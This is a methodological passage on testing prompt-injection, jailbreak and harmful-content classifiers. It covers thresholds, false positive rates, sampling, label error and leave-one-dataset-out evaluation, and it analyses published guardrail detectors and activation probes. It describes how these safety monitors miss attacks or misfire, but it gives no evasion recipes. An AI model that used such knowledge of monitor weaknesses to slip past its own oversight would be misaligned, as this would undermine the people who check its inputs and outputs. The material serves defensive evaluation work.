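The average false positive rate was even more misleading in Fomin's test of a prompted judge. He gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of instructions for spotting attacks. The set that told the model to act as a security analyst caught 93.0% of indirect injections, twice as many as the next best, with an overall false positive rate of 18.9%. But it flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Its flags would be close to worthless in an email assistant, since harmless emails trigger them almost as often as attacks do. The judge also outputs only yes or no, so an operator has no threshold to raise and can only reword the instructions.

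Long documents may be another weak point. *PIShield*, which introduced a detector of the same name in 2025, reports extremely high false positive rates for three rival detectors on long harmless texts.

### Setting a threshold and freezing it

If a classifier returns graded scores, the tester can choose the false positive rate instead of accepting the one that comes with the default threshold. The procedure has four steps:

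1. Choose the highest tolerable false positive rate, α. A team that can review 100 false alarms among 100,000 harmless messages a day can tolerate 0.1%.
2. Score a set of harmless examples, called the calibration set, and place the threshold so that a share α of them score above it.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Measure the false positive rate at that threshold on harmless examples from other corpora, and recall on the harmful examples.

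Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the second step as a quantile. With s(x) for the score of a text x and C for the calibration set,

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x) over all x in C.

The actual false positive rate on another harmless set B is then the share of examples in B with s(x) > τ. It should be close to α if B resembles C.

The calibration set has to be large enough for the target false positive rate. At a target of 1%, only two of 200 examples may score above the threshold, so a couple of unusual prompts determine where it is set. Accurate labels matter just as much. Suppose a team calibrates on 1,000 logged messages at 1%, and ten of them are harmful but were mistaken for harmless. If those ten get the highest scores, they will be the only messages above the threshold. It will then be too high to flag any harmless message in the set, and possibly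 too high to flag most attacks.

Some classifiers reach a low false positive rate only at an extreme threshold, or at no threshold below the maximum. Jacob and colleagues had to raise PromptGuard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988 to bring its false positive rate down to about 1%, because so many harmless inputs scored close to 1. An early detector from the company ProtectAI did not reach a rate of 0.1% at any threshold below 1.0.

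Freezing the threshold matters because choosing a new one for each test set makes almost any classifier look better. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the corpus. Using the default of 0.5 on BIPIA instead of the best threshold for that corpus lowered F1 by 17 points. An operator cannot tune the threshold to each corpus, since incoming messages are unlabeled and not sorted by corpus.

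*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one image-and-text dataset and applied them to another. False positive rates on the new dataset reached 79% for one model and 67% for the other. Resetting the threshold on the new dataset's harmless examples corrected this in every configuration, but the evaluation reused those same examples, so the paper says the result does not guarantee future false positive rates.

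Jacob and colleagues made a milder version of the same mistake. They set their thresholds on the evaluation data and write that they should have used the validation data. Since their validation data came from different corpora, a threshold set on it might well have missed its target on the evaluation data.

### Frozen thresholds on other harmless corpora

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, followed the procedure with two probes on Vicuna-7B, one reading a middle layer and the other an early layer. They set both thresholds to block 1% of an outside corpus of 805 general instructions, then applied them to 400 prompts from OR-Bench and to 100 harmless prompts that the creators of JailbreakBench wrote as counterparts to harmful ones.

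| Share blocked | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration corpus | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 89% | 21% |

The middle-layer probe caught 89% of harmful prompts, but it also flagged 26% of harmless prompts from the same benchmark, well above its 1% target. Reporting the recall with the target rate would therefore be misleading. The early-layer probe met its false positive target on OR-Bench but missed most harmful prompts. It also separated two harmless corpora from each other (AUC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643), so Alotaibi and Ahmed regard it as largely a topic detector.

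Both of these harmless sets contain difficult prompts by design, which leaves open whether a threshold would hold on ordinary user messages. Tehabsim and colleagues tested that. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts and applied them to messages from real users, with five detectors on each of four language models. On WildChat, the realised rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. These are the results for a linear probe on ToxicChat, with recall averaged over twelve families of jailbreak:

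| | False positive rate, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The last column shows the effect of calibrating the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts instead. The false positive rate fell back to about 5% or below, but recall dropped by 20 to 36 points. Much of the recall at the Dolly threshold had come from flagging more prompts overall, both harmful and harmless.

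Tehabsim and colleagues checked some other explanations. They tested the effect of calibration set size on one detector, and a ToxicChat set as small as the Dolly set still gave a lower false positive rate, so size was not the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. The probe's training data included Dolly prompts, which probably lowered those prompts' scores and therefore the threshold. But a filter based only on how predictable the text is, which had no such training data, also overshot its target on all four models.

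A threshold can fail on new harmless texts even when they come from the same population of users. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity, using replies from two models. The authors chose a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies per model. When they changed the request templates and source formats but kept the tasks legitimate, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Had the new replies resembled the old ones, the calibration result would have implied a false positive rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. Using the stricter threshold to avoid false alarms had also reduced the number of real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

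Thresholds do sometimes transfer reasonably well. Jacob and colleagues set thresholds for their own detector on text from applications that embed a language model, and applied them to chatbot prompts. They compared two versions of the detector, one trained on both kinds of text and one trained without chat:

| Target on application text | On chat, trained with chat | On chat, trained without chat |
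|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

Training on both kinds of text kept the actual rate within about twice the target. Without chat data, it was more than six times the strictest target. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

The calibration set should resemble the expected traffic as closely as possible, and a tester should report the measured false-alarm rate separately for each harmless corpus. An operator who must keep false alarms below α for every group of users can compute a threshold for each group and use the highest. Recall will then depend on the group whose harmless messages look most like attacks to the classifier.

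### Why AUC can stay high while a threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by 0.2. But that rise may put many more harmless messages above a fixed threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) observed this without changing any text. They froze a probe and its threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. In the first phase, rescoring the stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold returned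 the rate to its target without new labels. A team that runs a probe should therefore keep its calibration set, rescore it after every model update, and reset the threshold.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still have low recall at a threshold that meets its target false positive rate. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the remaining 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is higher than every attack's score, so recall is zero.

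Tehabsim and colleagues found a case very close to this. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, had an AUC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks against Llama 2. It caught 11.4% of them at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Averaged over all twelve families on Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.962 and caught 17.4% of attacks with a threshold set for 1% false positives. The best activation-based detector at that target caught 41.6%. The attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

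### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

Two classifiers at their default thresholds usually differ in both recall and false positive rate, which makes it hard to tell whether one is better or just flags more. If at least one of them returns graded scores, a tester can move its threshold until the false positive rates match and then compare recall. Fomin did this for his probe and Prompt Guard 2:

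| | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, threshold 0.9 | Probe, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Recall on harmful requests | 36.7% | 64.7% | 45.8% |
| Recall on jailbreaks | 48.5% | 59.5% | 20.4% |
| Recall on indirect injections | 37.3% | 53.1% | 20.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the probe leads in all three categories, but at matched rates it leads only on harmful requests. According to the paper's summary, the probe leads all three of its main rivals on indirect injections at matched rates, but in these figures it does not lead Prompt Guard 2. Recall at the matched thresholds may have been calculated slightly differently, as the comparison with Llama Guard 3 suggested, but a 28-point deficit on jailbreaks is too large to dismiss for that reason.

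A match also holds only for the harmless examples used to set the threshold. Enron emails account for about 63% of the probe's false alarms at the default threshold, so they probably have a large influence on the matched threshold too. An operator whose users never paste in emails could set a lower threshold, and the comparison might give a different result.

The chosen rate matters as well. Jacob and colleagues compared detectors at four false positive rates on about 24,000 examples:

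| | AUC | Recall at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield (8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but lower recall at a 1% false positive rate. The paper concludes that InjecGuard is better at low false positive rates, but PromptGuard has higher recall at 0.1% and lower recall again at 0.05%. A 0.05% rate means at most 12 false alarms in 24,000 harmless examples, so a few prompts could change which classifier ranks higher.

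PromptShield's lead is much too large for that explanation. However, its developers trained it on data they assembled alongside the test set, which uses the same four attack templates with different linking phrases. In Meta's own evaluation, PromptGuard had a recall of 71% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 12.8% here. So even at the same false positive rate, recall depends on both the harmful and the harmless examples.

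### Scores as probabilities

Calibration can also mean that a classifier's scores can be read as probabilities, so that nine in ten inputs with a score of 0.9 are harmful. PromptGuard's scores clearly fail this test on Jacob and colleagues' data, because about 1% of harmless inputs scored above 0.99988 and only 12.8% of attacks did.

Even perfectly calibrated scores lose their meaning when prevalence changes. On a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is harmful. If the texts within each class stay the same but only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become

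9 × (1/999) ≈ 0.009,

or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who blocked everything above 0.9 in the belief that nine in ten such messages were harmful would be wrong about almost all the messages with scores near that threshold. The correction requires an estimate of prevalence in use, whereas a threshold set for a chosen false positive rate requires only harmless examples that resemble the traffic.

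## Drawing and labelling the sample

After choosing the corpora, a tester has to decide which texts to draw, how many, and how to label each one. These decisions can change the measured error rates considerably, even when the classifier and the corpora stay the same.

### Four ways to draw examples

Random sampling gives every text the same chance of selection, so the sample reproduces the population's mix apart from chance variation. But most harms are rare, so a random sample may contain few or no examples of them. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022, eight by language and four by country. On average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the number of hateful tweets ranged from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one. A kind of harm that occurs once in 100,000 texts would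 be missing from about 82% of samples of this size.

Keyword or topic sampling collects texts that contain chosen search words or discuss subjects that tend to attract abuse. It can yield many more harmful examples for the same labelling effort, but it leaves out harm that people express in other words or on other subjects. It also limits the harmless examples to texts that match the search, so the test doesn't measure how the classifier treats other harmless texts.

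A tester can also take the texts that an existing classifier scores highest. This leaves out the harmful texts that the classifier scores low, which may be most of them. In most of the *HateDay* samples, the top 1% of tweets by the best model's score contained less than half of the hate. Political hate was over-represented in the hate outside that top 1% in ten of the twelve samples, and so were tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. If the tester measures the same classifier on this kind of sample, recall will be close to 100% regardless of how much harm the classifier misses overall. Testers can avoid this by drawing some texts from every score range and weighting each by the inverse of its chance of selection.

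Finally, a language model can write the examples. It can fill any category on demand, but it leaves out attacks that it can't produce or refuses to write. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate a test set of 50 prompts, and they acknowledge that the model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. A classifier trained on public attacks would have an advantage on such a set.

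Evaluators can combine the methods if they keep the results separate. A random sample gives the false positive rate and a rough overall recall, and targeted samples give recall on harms too rare to show up in the random sample.

### Topic sampling and shortcuts

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six corpora of abusive posts by training and testing the same simple text classifier on each. Three of the corpora began as random samples whose share of abuse was then raised, for example by adding posts from Wikipedia users blocked for personal attacks. The classifier's F1 on these was between 83.3 and 88.2. The other three were collected using chosen topics or search words, and F1 on these was between 70.4 and 80.5.

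The score of 80.5 was for a collection of 16,165 tweets that was then by far the most widely used corpus in the field. The score was surprisingly high, given that fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an openly abusive word. The search used to collect the tweets had returned many about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter corpus closer to a random sample, the words most strongly associated with abuse were mostly swear words and slurs.

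Wiegand and colleagues then took a classifier trained on the topic-based corpus and tested it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive. The word "football" had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how researchers assembled the corpus. The shortcut also works on a test set drawn by the same search, so the problem did not show up in the ordinary test score.

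Removing 25 such topic words from the corpus lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search words instead lowered it to 76.3. A classifier could also do well by recognising the writers' style or favourite subjects, because two people had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one person had written 99% of the racist ones. When Wiegand and colleagues trained on this corpus and tested on the other five, F1 was between 53.0 and 61.7. Training on one of the two largest near-random corpora and testing on the other gave an F1 of about 85.

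These six corpora came from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't separate the sampling method from the source. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random and topic samples from the same corpus, and did this for two corpora. Each result below is the F1 on abusive posts, averaged over three samples of 20,000:

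| | Wikipedia discussions | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 65.6 | 33.7 |
| Sample from many topics | 52.0 | 28.9 |
| Sample from one topic ("Trump") | not tested | 38.9 |

Changing the source moved F1 by 32 points on random samples, while switching from random to broad topic sampling moved it by 14 points on one corpus and 5 on the other. This supports the paper's conclusion that the source can matter more than the sampling method. However, the paper also puts the difference between the two methods at about 1%, which does not match these results. Topic sampling doesn't always lower the score. The single-topic sample had a higher F1 than the random one, possibly in part because its prevalence was higher (13.6% compared with 8.1%).

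Both studies trained a new classifier on each kind of sample, so their results combine the sample's effect on training with its effect on testing. To isolate the effect of the test data, a tester has to run the same trained classifiers on several samples.

### A random day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate-speech models, two prompted language models and the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. They ran them on the random tweets, on a tenth of the existing academic hate-speech data for each language or country, and on HateCheck, a suite of test cases for known difficulties in detecting hate speech. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the random tweets.

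Prevalence must account for some of this gap. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.7% on a typical *HateDay* sample. The paper doesn't report the prevalence of the academic data, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 40% to 9.4% is due to prevalence alone.

Prevalence is a less convincing explanation for changes in the ranking. These are the results for Spanish, with 95% confidence margins for the random tweets:

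| | Academic data | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 8.2% ± 1.6 |
| DehateBERT | 60.3% | 3.3% ± 1.0 |
| Chilean Spanish model | 54.9% | 11.6% ± 3.3 |
| Perspective API | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |

Perspective ranks last on the academic data and first by a wide margin on the random tweets. The open models may have had an advantage on the academic data if some of it was in their training data. Someone who used only the academic results to choose a classifier for Spanish tweets would have chosen the wrong one.

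For each sample, the paper also reports how much of the hate the best model catches when it flags a given share of all tweets. Because hate is so rare, that share is close to the false positive rate, so the results barely depend on prevalence. Flagging 1% of tweets caught 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Flagging 10% caught 70–90% in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. The models therefore rank hateful tweets well above most others, but they miss most of the hate at a false positive rate of about 1%.

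Many false alarms were tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful, such as insults and swearing that don't attack a group. These tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. The misses seem related to the subjects researchers had studied. Average precision was higher where the targets of hate in the academic datasets resembled those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples), but it did not correlate significantly with the amount of academic data. In eight of the twelve samples, political hate was more common in the random tweets than in the academic datasets. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it is based on only twelve data points.

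All of these tweets come from one platform on one day, and the task is detecting hate speech. The gap may be much larger or smaller for messages to a chatbot, but a classifier's developers could measure it the same way.

### Keeping only the difficult examples

When classifiers score close to 100%, testers sometimes keep only the examples that a particular classifier gets wrong. This necessarily lowers that classifier's score to zero and can reverse a ranking of classifiers.

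Suppose classifier A labels 900 of 1,000 examples correctly and classifier B labels 850 correctly, and they both get 60 of the same examples wrong. If the tester keeps only the 100 examples that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If the tester keeps only the 150 that B got wrong, B scores 0% and A scores 60%. Neither result shows which classifier is more accurate on the original 1,000 examples.

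Less extreme filters have similar effects. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied them on four general language tasks, using 18 models in turn as the filter. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations, removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few examples were being removed. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

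The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Scores fell more for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, so a filtered test can exaggerate how difficult the task is for them. Some of the reordering may also be noise, since a few examples can change the ranking when scores are within ten points of each other.

This kind of filter also collects labelling mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, and a classifier gives the correct answer for 95% of those and 95% of the rest. It will disagree with the label on 19 of the 20 mislabelled examples and 49 of the other 980. The mislabelled examples would make up 28% of the difficult set, compared with 2% of the original. Phang and colleagues found that their filter disproportionately kept examples on which annotators had disagreed. Some of those were probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but a single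 correct answer is hard to justify in either case.

Difficult sets are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new version has fixed them. But a comparison should exclude the model used to select the examples, along with any closely related models. Results on the unfiltered set should appear next to those on the filtered set.

### Labels that follow another definition

A classifier can also appear to fail because the test labels follow a different definition of harm. In the Nigerian part of *HateDay*, an open model specialised for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for the Perspective API. Tonneau and colleagues note that they based their labelling guidelines partly on the definition used to train the specialised model, which may have favoured it.

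In *GuardNet*, Neves and colleagues compared a small detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks with other detectors on two test sets. A detector from Protect AI scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on one set, 50 generated prompts, and 0.000 on the other, JBB-Behaviors, which contains 200 harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench. They attribute the first score to memorised public data and call the second a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

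But Protect AI built the detector for a different task, classifying prompt injections in English, and warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for something harmful, with no hidden instructions and no attempt to override existing ones, so the detector is correct by its own definition to let them all through. A recall of zero shows that it doesn't cover harmful requests, which matters to an operator who needs that coverage, but it doesn't measure how well the detector catches new prompt injections.

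The full results on JBB-Behaviors raise more questions. The last row shows what a rule that flagged everything would get, given that half of the prompts are harmful:

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (prompted) | 87% | 19% | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | 91% | 8% | 0.807 |
| GuardNet | 85% | 53% | 0.714 |
| Deepset's detector | 81% | 50% | 0.701 |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 1% | 0.000 |
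| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |

Neves and colleagues report each classifier's best F1 over a range of thresholds. Any classifier with graded scores would get an F1 of 0.667 at a threshold low enough to flag everything, so the 0.000 reported for the Protect AI detector cannot be its best. The lowest threshold they tried must have been above the detector's scores for all the harmful prompts. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 is only slightly better than flagging everything, and they chose its threshold on the same 200 prompts, although the paper calls this evaluation blind. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are also inconsistent, because its recall and false positive rate imply an F1 of about 0.91, which would put it first.

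The perfect score on the other set is weak evidence too. With no errors in fifty prompts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The set also included jailbreaks, which the detector supposedly doesn't detect. It flagged them anyway, perhaps because their wording resembled prompt injections. In Protect AI's own test, on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data, the detector had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 91.6%. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 9%. That test is closer to the detector's purpose, but it comes from the developer.

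Before running a test, it helps to read what each classifier is supposed to flag and check a few dozen harmful examples against that description. If most of the examples fall outside it, a low score should be reported as missing coverage.

### The same example under two policies

Some operators write their own policy and expect the classifier to follow it. In an ordinary test set, every example has a fixed label, so the results can't show whether a classifier applies the policy or just flags risky content.

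*PolicyShiftGuard* tests whether image classifiers apply the policy they are given. Its 2,000 test cases match 265 images with combinations of 28 policies, and 262 of the images are acceptable under some policies but violate others. For example, a medical education site might allow nudity that a family site would block. To calculate the Policy Shift Score, the benchmark groups cases by image and risk category, then pairs cases within each group that have opposite correct answers. A pair counts as correct only if the classifier gets both cases right, and the score is the average share of correct pairs across groups. A classifier that ignores the policy scores zero because it gives the same answer to both cases in every pair.

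| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The small general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, although its accuracy is close to chance. It seems to block most images regardless of the policy, which raises F1 when many of the cases are violations. The Policy Shift Score clearly separates the two models.

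PolicyShiftGuard-7B leads partly because its developers trained it on pairs of this kind. Its F1 was 86.8 on policy definitions like those in its training data and 67.0 on held-out definitions. The 3-billion-parameter version's F1 fell from 85.6 to 47.8. The benchmark covers only images and structured English policies, but a tester can apply the same method to text by writing one policy that permits a message and another that forbids it.

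### How many examples

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless examples is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so a classifier that raises no false alarms on them can only be shown to have a rate below about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm.

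The 95% margin of error for recall is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured recall and n is the number of harmful examples. At a recall of 90%, the margin is 5.9 points with 100 examples and 1.9 points with 1,000. At a recall of 50%, the margin would be about 18 points with the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample. If 0.7% of texts are harmful, collecting 1,000 harmful examples by random sampling would mean labelling about 143,000 texts, which explains why so many researchers search for harmful texts instead.

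Razo and Kübler drew three random samples of 20,000 posts from each of two corpora, Wikipedia and Civil Comments. F1 on abusive posts ranged from 64.6 to 66.6 for Wikipedia and from 32.1 to 35.3 for Civil Comments. A difference of two or three points between classifiers tested on separate samples of that size could therefore be due to sampling alone.

These formulas assume that the examples are independent, which prompts made from templates are not. If a classifier misses one version of a template, it will probably miss others. With n prompts in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between the results for two prompts in the same group, the effective sample size is

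n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 2,000 prompts made from 100 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3 within each template, the effective sample size is 2,000/6.7, or about 300 independent prompts. The margin of error at a recall of 90% grows from 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Writing more versions of the same templates hardly helps, because the effective sample size for 100 templates at this correlation can't exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. Adding another 100 templates with 20 prompts each would double the effective sample size.

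The correlation differs between classifiers and metrics, so a tester should estimate it from the results. A simpler option is to draw whole templates at random with replacement, recalculate the metric, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values is an approximate confidence interval. Neither method works if there are no false alarms, because the results have no variation. A cautious tester would then count templates instead of prompts and claim only that fewer than about 3% of such templates cause false alarms.

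Test cases can also be grouped by image or author. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, each image appears in seven or eight cases on average. If results for the same image also had a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 cases would be worth about 675 independent ones. In the corpus that Wiegand and colleagues criticised, a few people wrote most of the abusive tweets. One author wrote nearly 2,000 racist tweets, which are a large sample of that person's writing but represent only one racist author. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

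### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are texts that differ only in details such as a name, a link or the punctuation. Within a test set, they give one example extra weight and make the sample look larger than it is. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test set, the test partly measures how well the classifier memorized its training data.

A tester can easily find exact copies after removing differences in case and spacing. To find near-copies, the tester can measure how many short word sequences two texts share, or how similar the numerical representations of their meaning are, and then read some of the pairs just above and below the chosen similarity cut-off. Comparing meaning also catches paraphrases, but it may match a harmful request with its harmless counterpart because they share a topic, and the tester should keep both in the test.

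Whether to delete duplicates depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If attackers send the same jailbreak 10,000 times, an estimate of how many harmful messages get through should count all 10,000, while an estimate of how many different jailbreaks get through should count it once. The tester can keep one copy of each text, record how many times it occurred, and report both results.

Splits also need to be checked for overlap. The two halves of the *PolicyShiftGuard* test use 130 and 152 images, but the whole test has only 265, so 17 images appear in both halves. The second half therefore tests new policy definitions partly on images that the first half also uses.

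### Label error

Wrong labels limit what a test can measure. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless, and a share b of those labelled harmless are really harmful. If the mistakes are unrelated to how difficult the examples are, a classifier with a true recall of r and a true false positive rate of f will appear to have

measured recall = (1 − a)r + af

measured false positive rate = (1 − b)f + br.

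If 5% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless, a classifier with a true recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a measured recall of 94.1%. Label errors distort a low false positive rate much more. If 1% of the examples labelled harmless are actually harmful, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a true false positive rate of 0.1% would have a measured false positive rate of 1.0%, and most of the apparent false positives would be harmful examples that it had correctly flagged.

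When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can also make many of the harmful labels wrong. A sample of 20,000 texts with a prevalence of 0.7% has 140 harmful examples. If annotators wrongly marked only 0.2% of the harmless texts as harmful, they would add about 40 false examples, and over a fifth of the harmful labels would be wrong. This can happen even when overall agreement is high. All three *HateDay* annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but the great majority of tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, so this figure is little evidence of how well they agreed on hate. Agreement on the examples that at least one annotator marked as harmful would be more informative.

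Agreement between models can also be misleading because people may not agree with the resulting labels. For *PolicyShiftGuard*, three vision-language models described the images, and fixed rules turned their descriptions into labels. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the details, but people who judged the test cases without seeing the labels matched them only 88% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. Some of those differences must be human mistakes, because a separate check of label quality passed 95% of the cases. Even so, a difference of two or three points between classifiers near that level would be hard to interpret.

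The quickest way to find wrong labels is to reread every example on which the classifier and the label disagree. Doing only this favours the classifier, because each correction removes one of its errors, while wrong labels that match its output are never found. The tester should therefore also have a random sample of the agreements relabelled by people who cannot see the classifier's output. When comparing several classifiers, the tester should review the disagreements of all of them, because otherwise the classifier whose errors were checked most will gain an advantage.

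## Testing on data sources the classifier has not seen

A tester who also trains the classifier has to decide which examples to keep out of training. The usual method is to pool all the corpora, shuffle the examples and set aside a random fifth for the test. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester repeats this with a different fifth each time, until every example has been in the test set once. Both methods keep the test examples out of training but leave in thousands of others from the same corpora.

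### Why a random split misleads

Suppose one corpus contains only harmful requests and another only harmless company emails. A rule that flags every text without a subject line would label almost all test examples from these corpora correctly, although the rule does not depend on whether a text is harmful. It would also flag any harmless question a user typed.

Knowing the source also helps when some corpora contain both classes. If corpus k supplies a share w_k of the examples, and a share q_k of its examples are harmful, then a rule that knows only the corpus and always gives its more common label has

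accuracy = Σ w_k × max(q_k, 1 − q_k).

Fomin assembled a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. He merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 for most of his tests. Six of these contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones. With his figures, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. If the rule instead scored each prompt by the share of harmful prompts in its dataset, its AUC would be 0.974. A classifier could therefore get an excellent score on a random split of this benchmark using only clues to each prompt's source.

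Clues to a prompt's source dataset are easy to find. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when he first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Always choosing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

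### Leave-one-dataset-out and its alternatives

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) keeps a whole corpus out of training:

1. Remove texts that occur in more than one corpus, and merge corpora that share a template or an origin.
2. Set aside one corpus, D_i.
3. Train the classifier on all the other corpora, and use only those to choose its settings and threshold.
4. Test it on D_i, and record recall on the harmful examples and the false positive rate on the harmless ones.
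5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every corpus, and report each result separately before averaging.

In symbols,

LODO_i = M(f_−i, D_i),

where f_−i is the classifier trained on every corpus except D_i, and M is the chosen metric. With K corpora, the tester has to train K classifiers. This takes minutes for a linear probe but may be too expensive for a large guard model.

The first step is easy to overlook. Fomin writes that LODO eliminates leaks from duplicate prompts, but if a held-out prompt has a copy in another dataset, that copy stays in the training data. Duplicates among his harmless datasets make up 10.5% of his prompts. The third step matters because Fomin chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to read by comparing accuracy under LODO, so the LODO results for those models are probably slightly too high.

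A tester can also hold out something other than a corpus:

| Held out | What the test estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Performance on more texts from the same corpora | Rewards recognising the corpus |
| One corpus | Performance on a new source | Other corpora may share its methods |
| One attack category | Performance on a new type of attack | Results depend on how the tester draws the categories |
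| A later time period | Performance on future inputs | Needs dated examples, and old attacks keep coming back |
| Groups from one template | Performance on new templates | The corpus's format remains in the training data |

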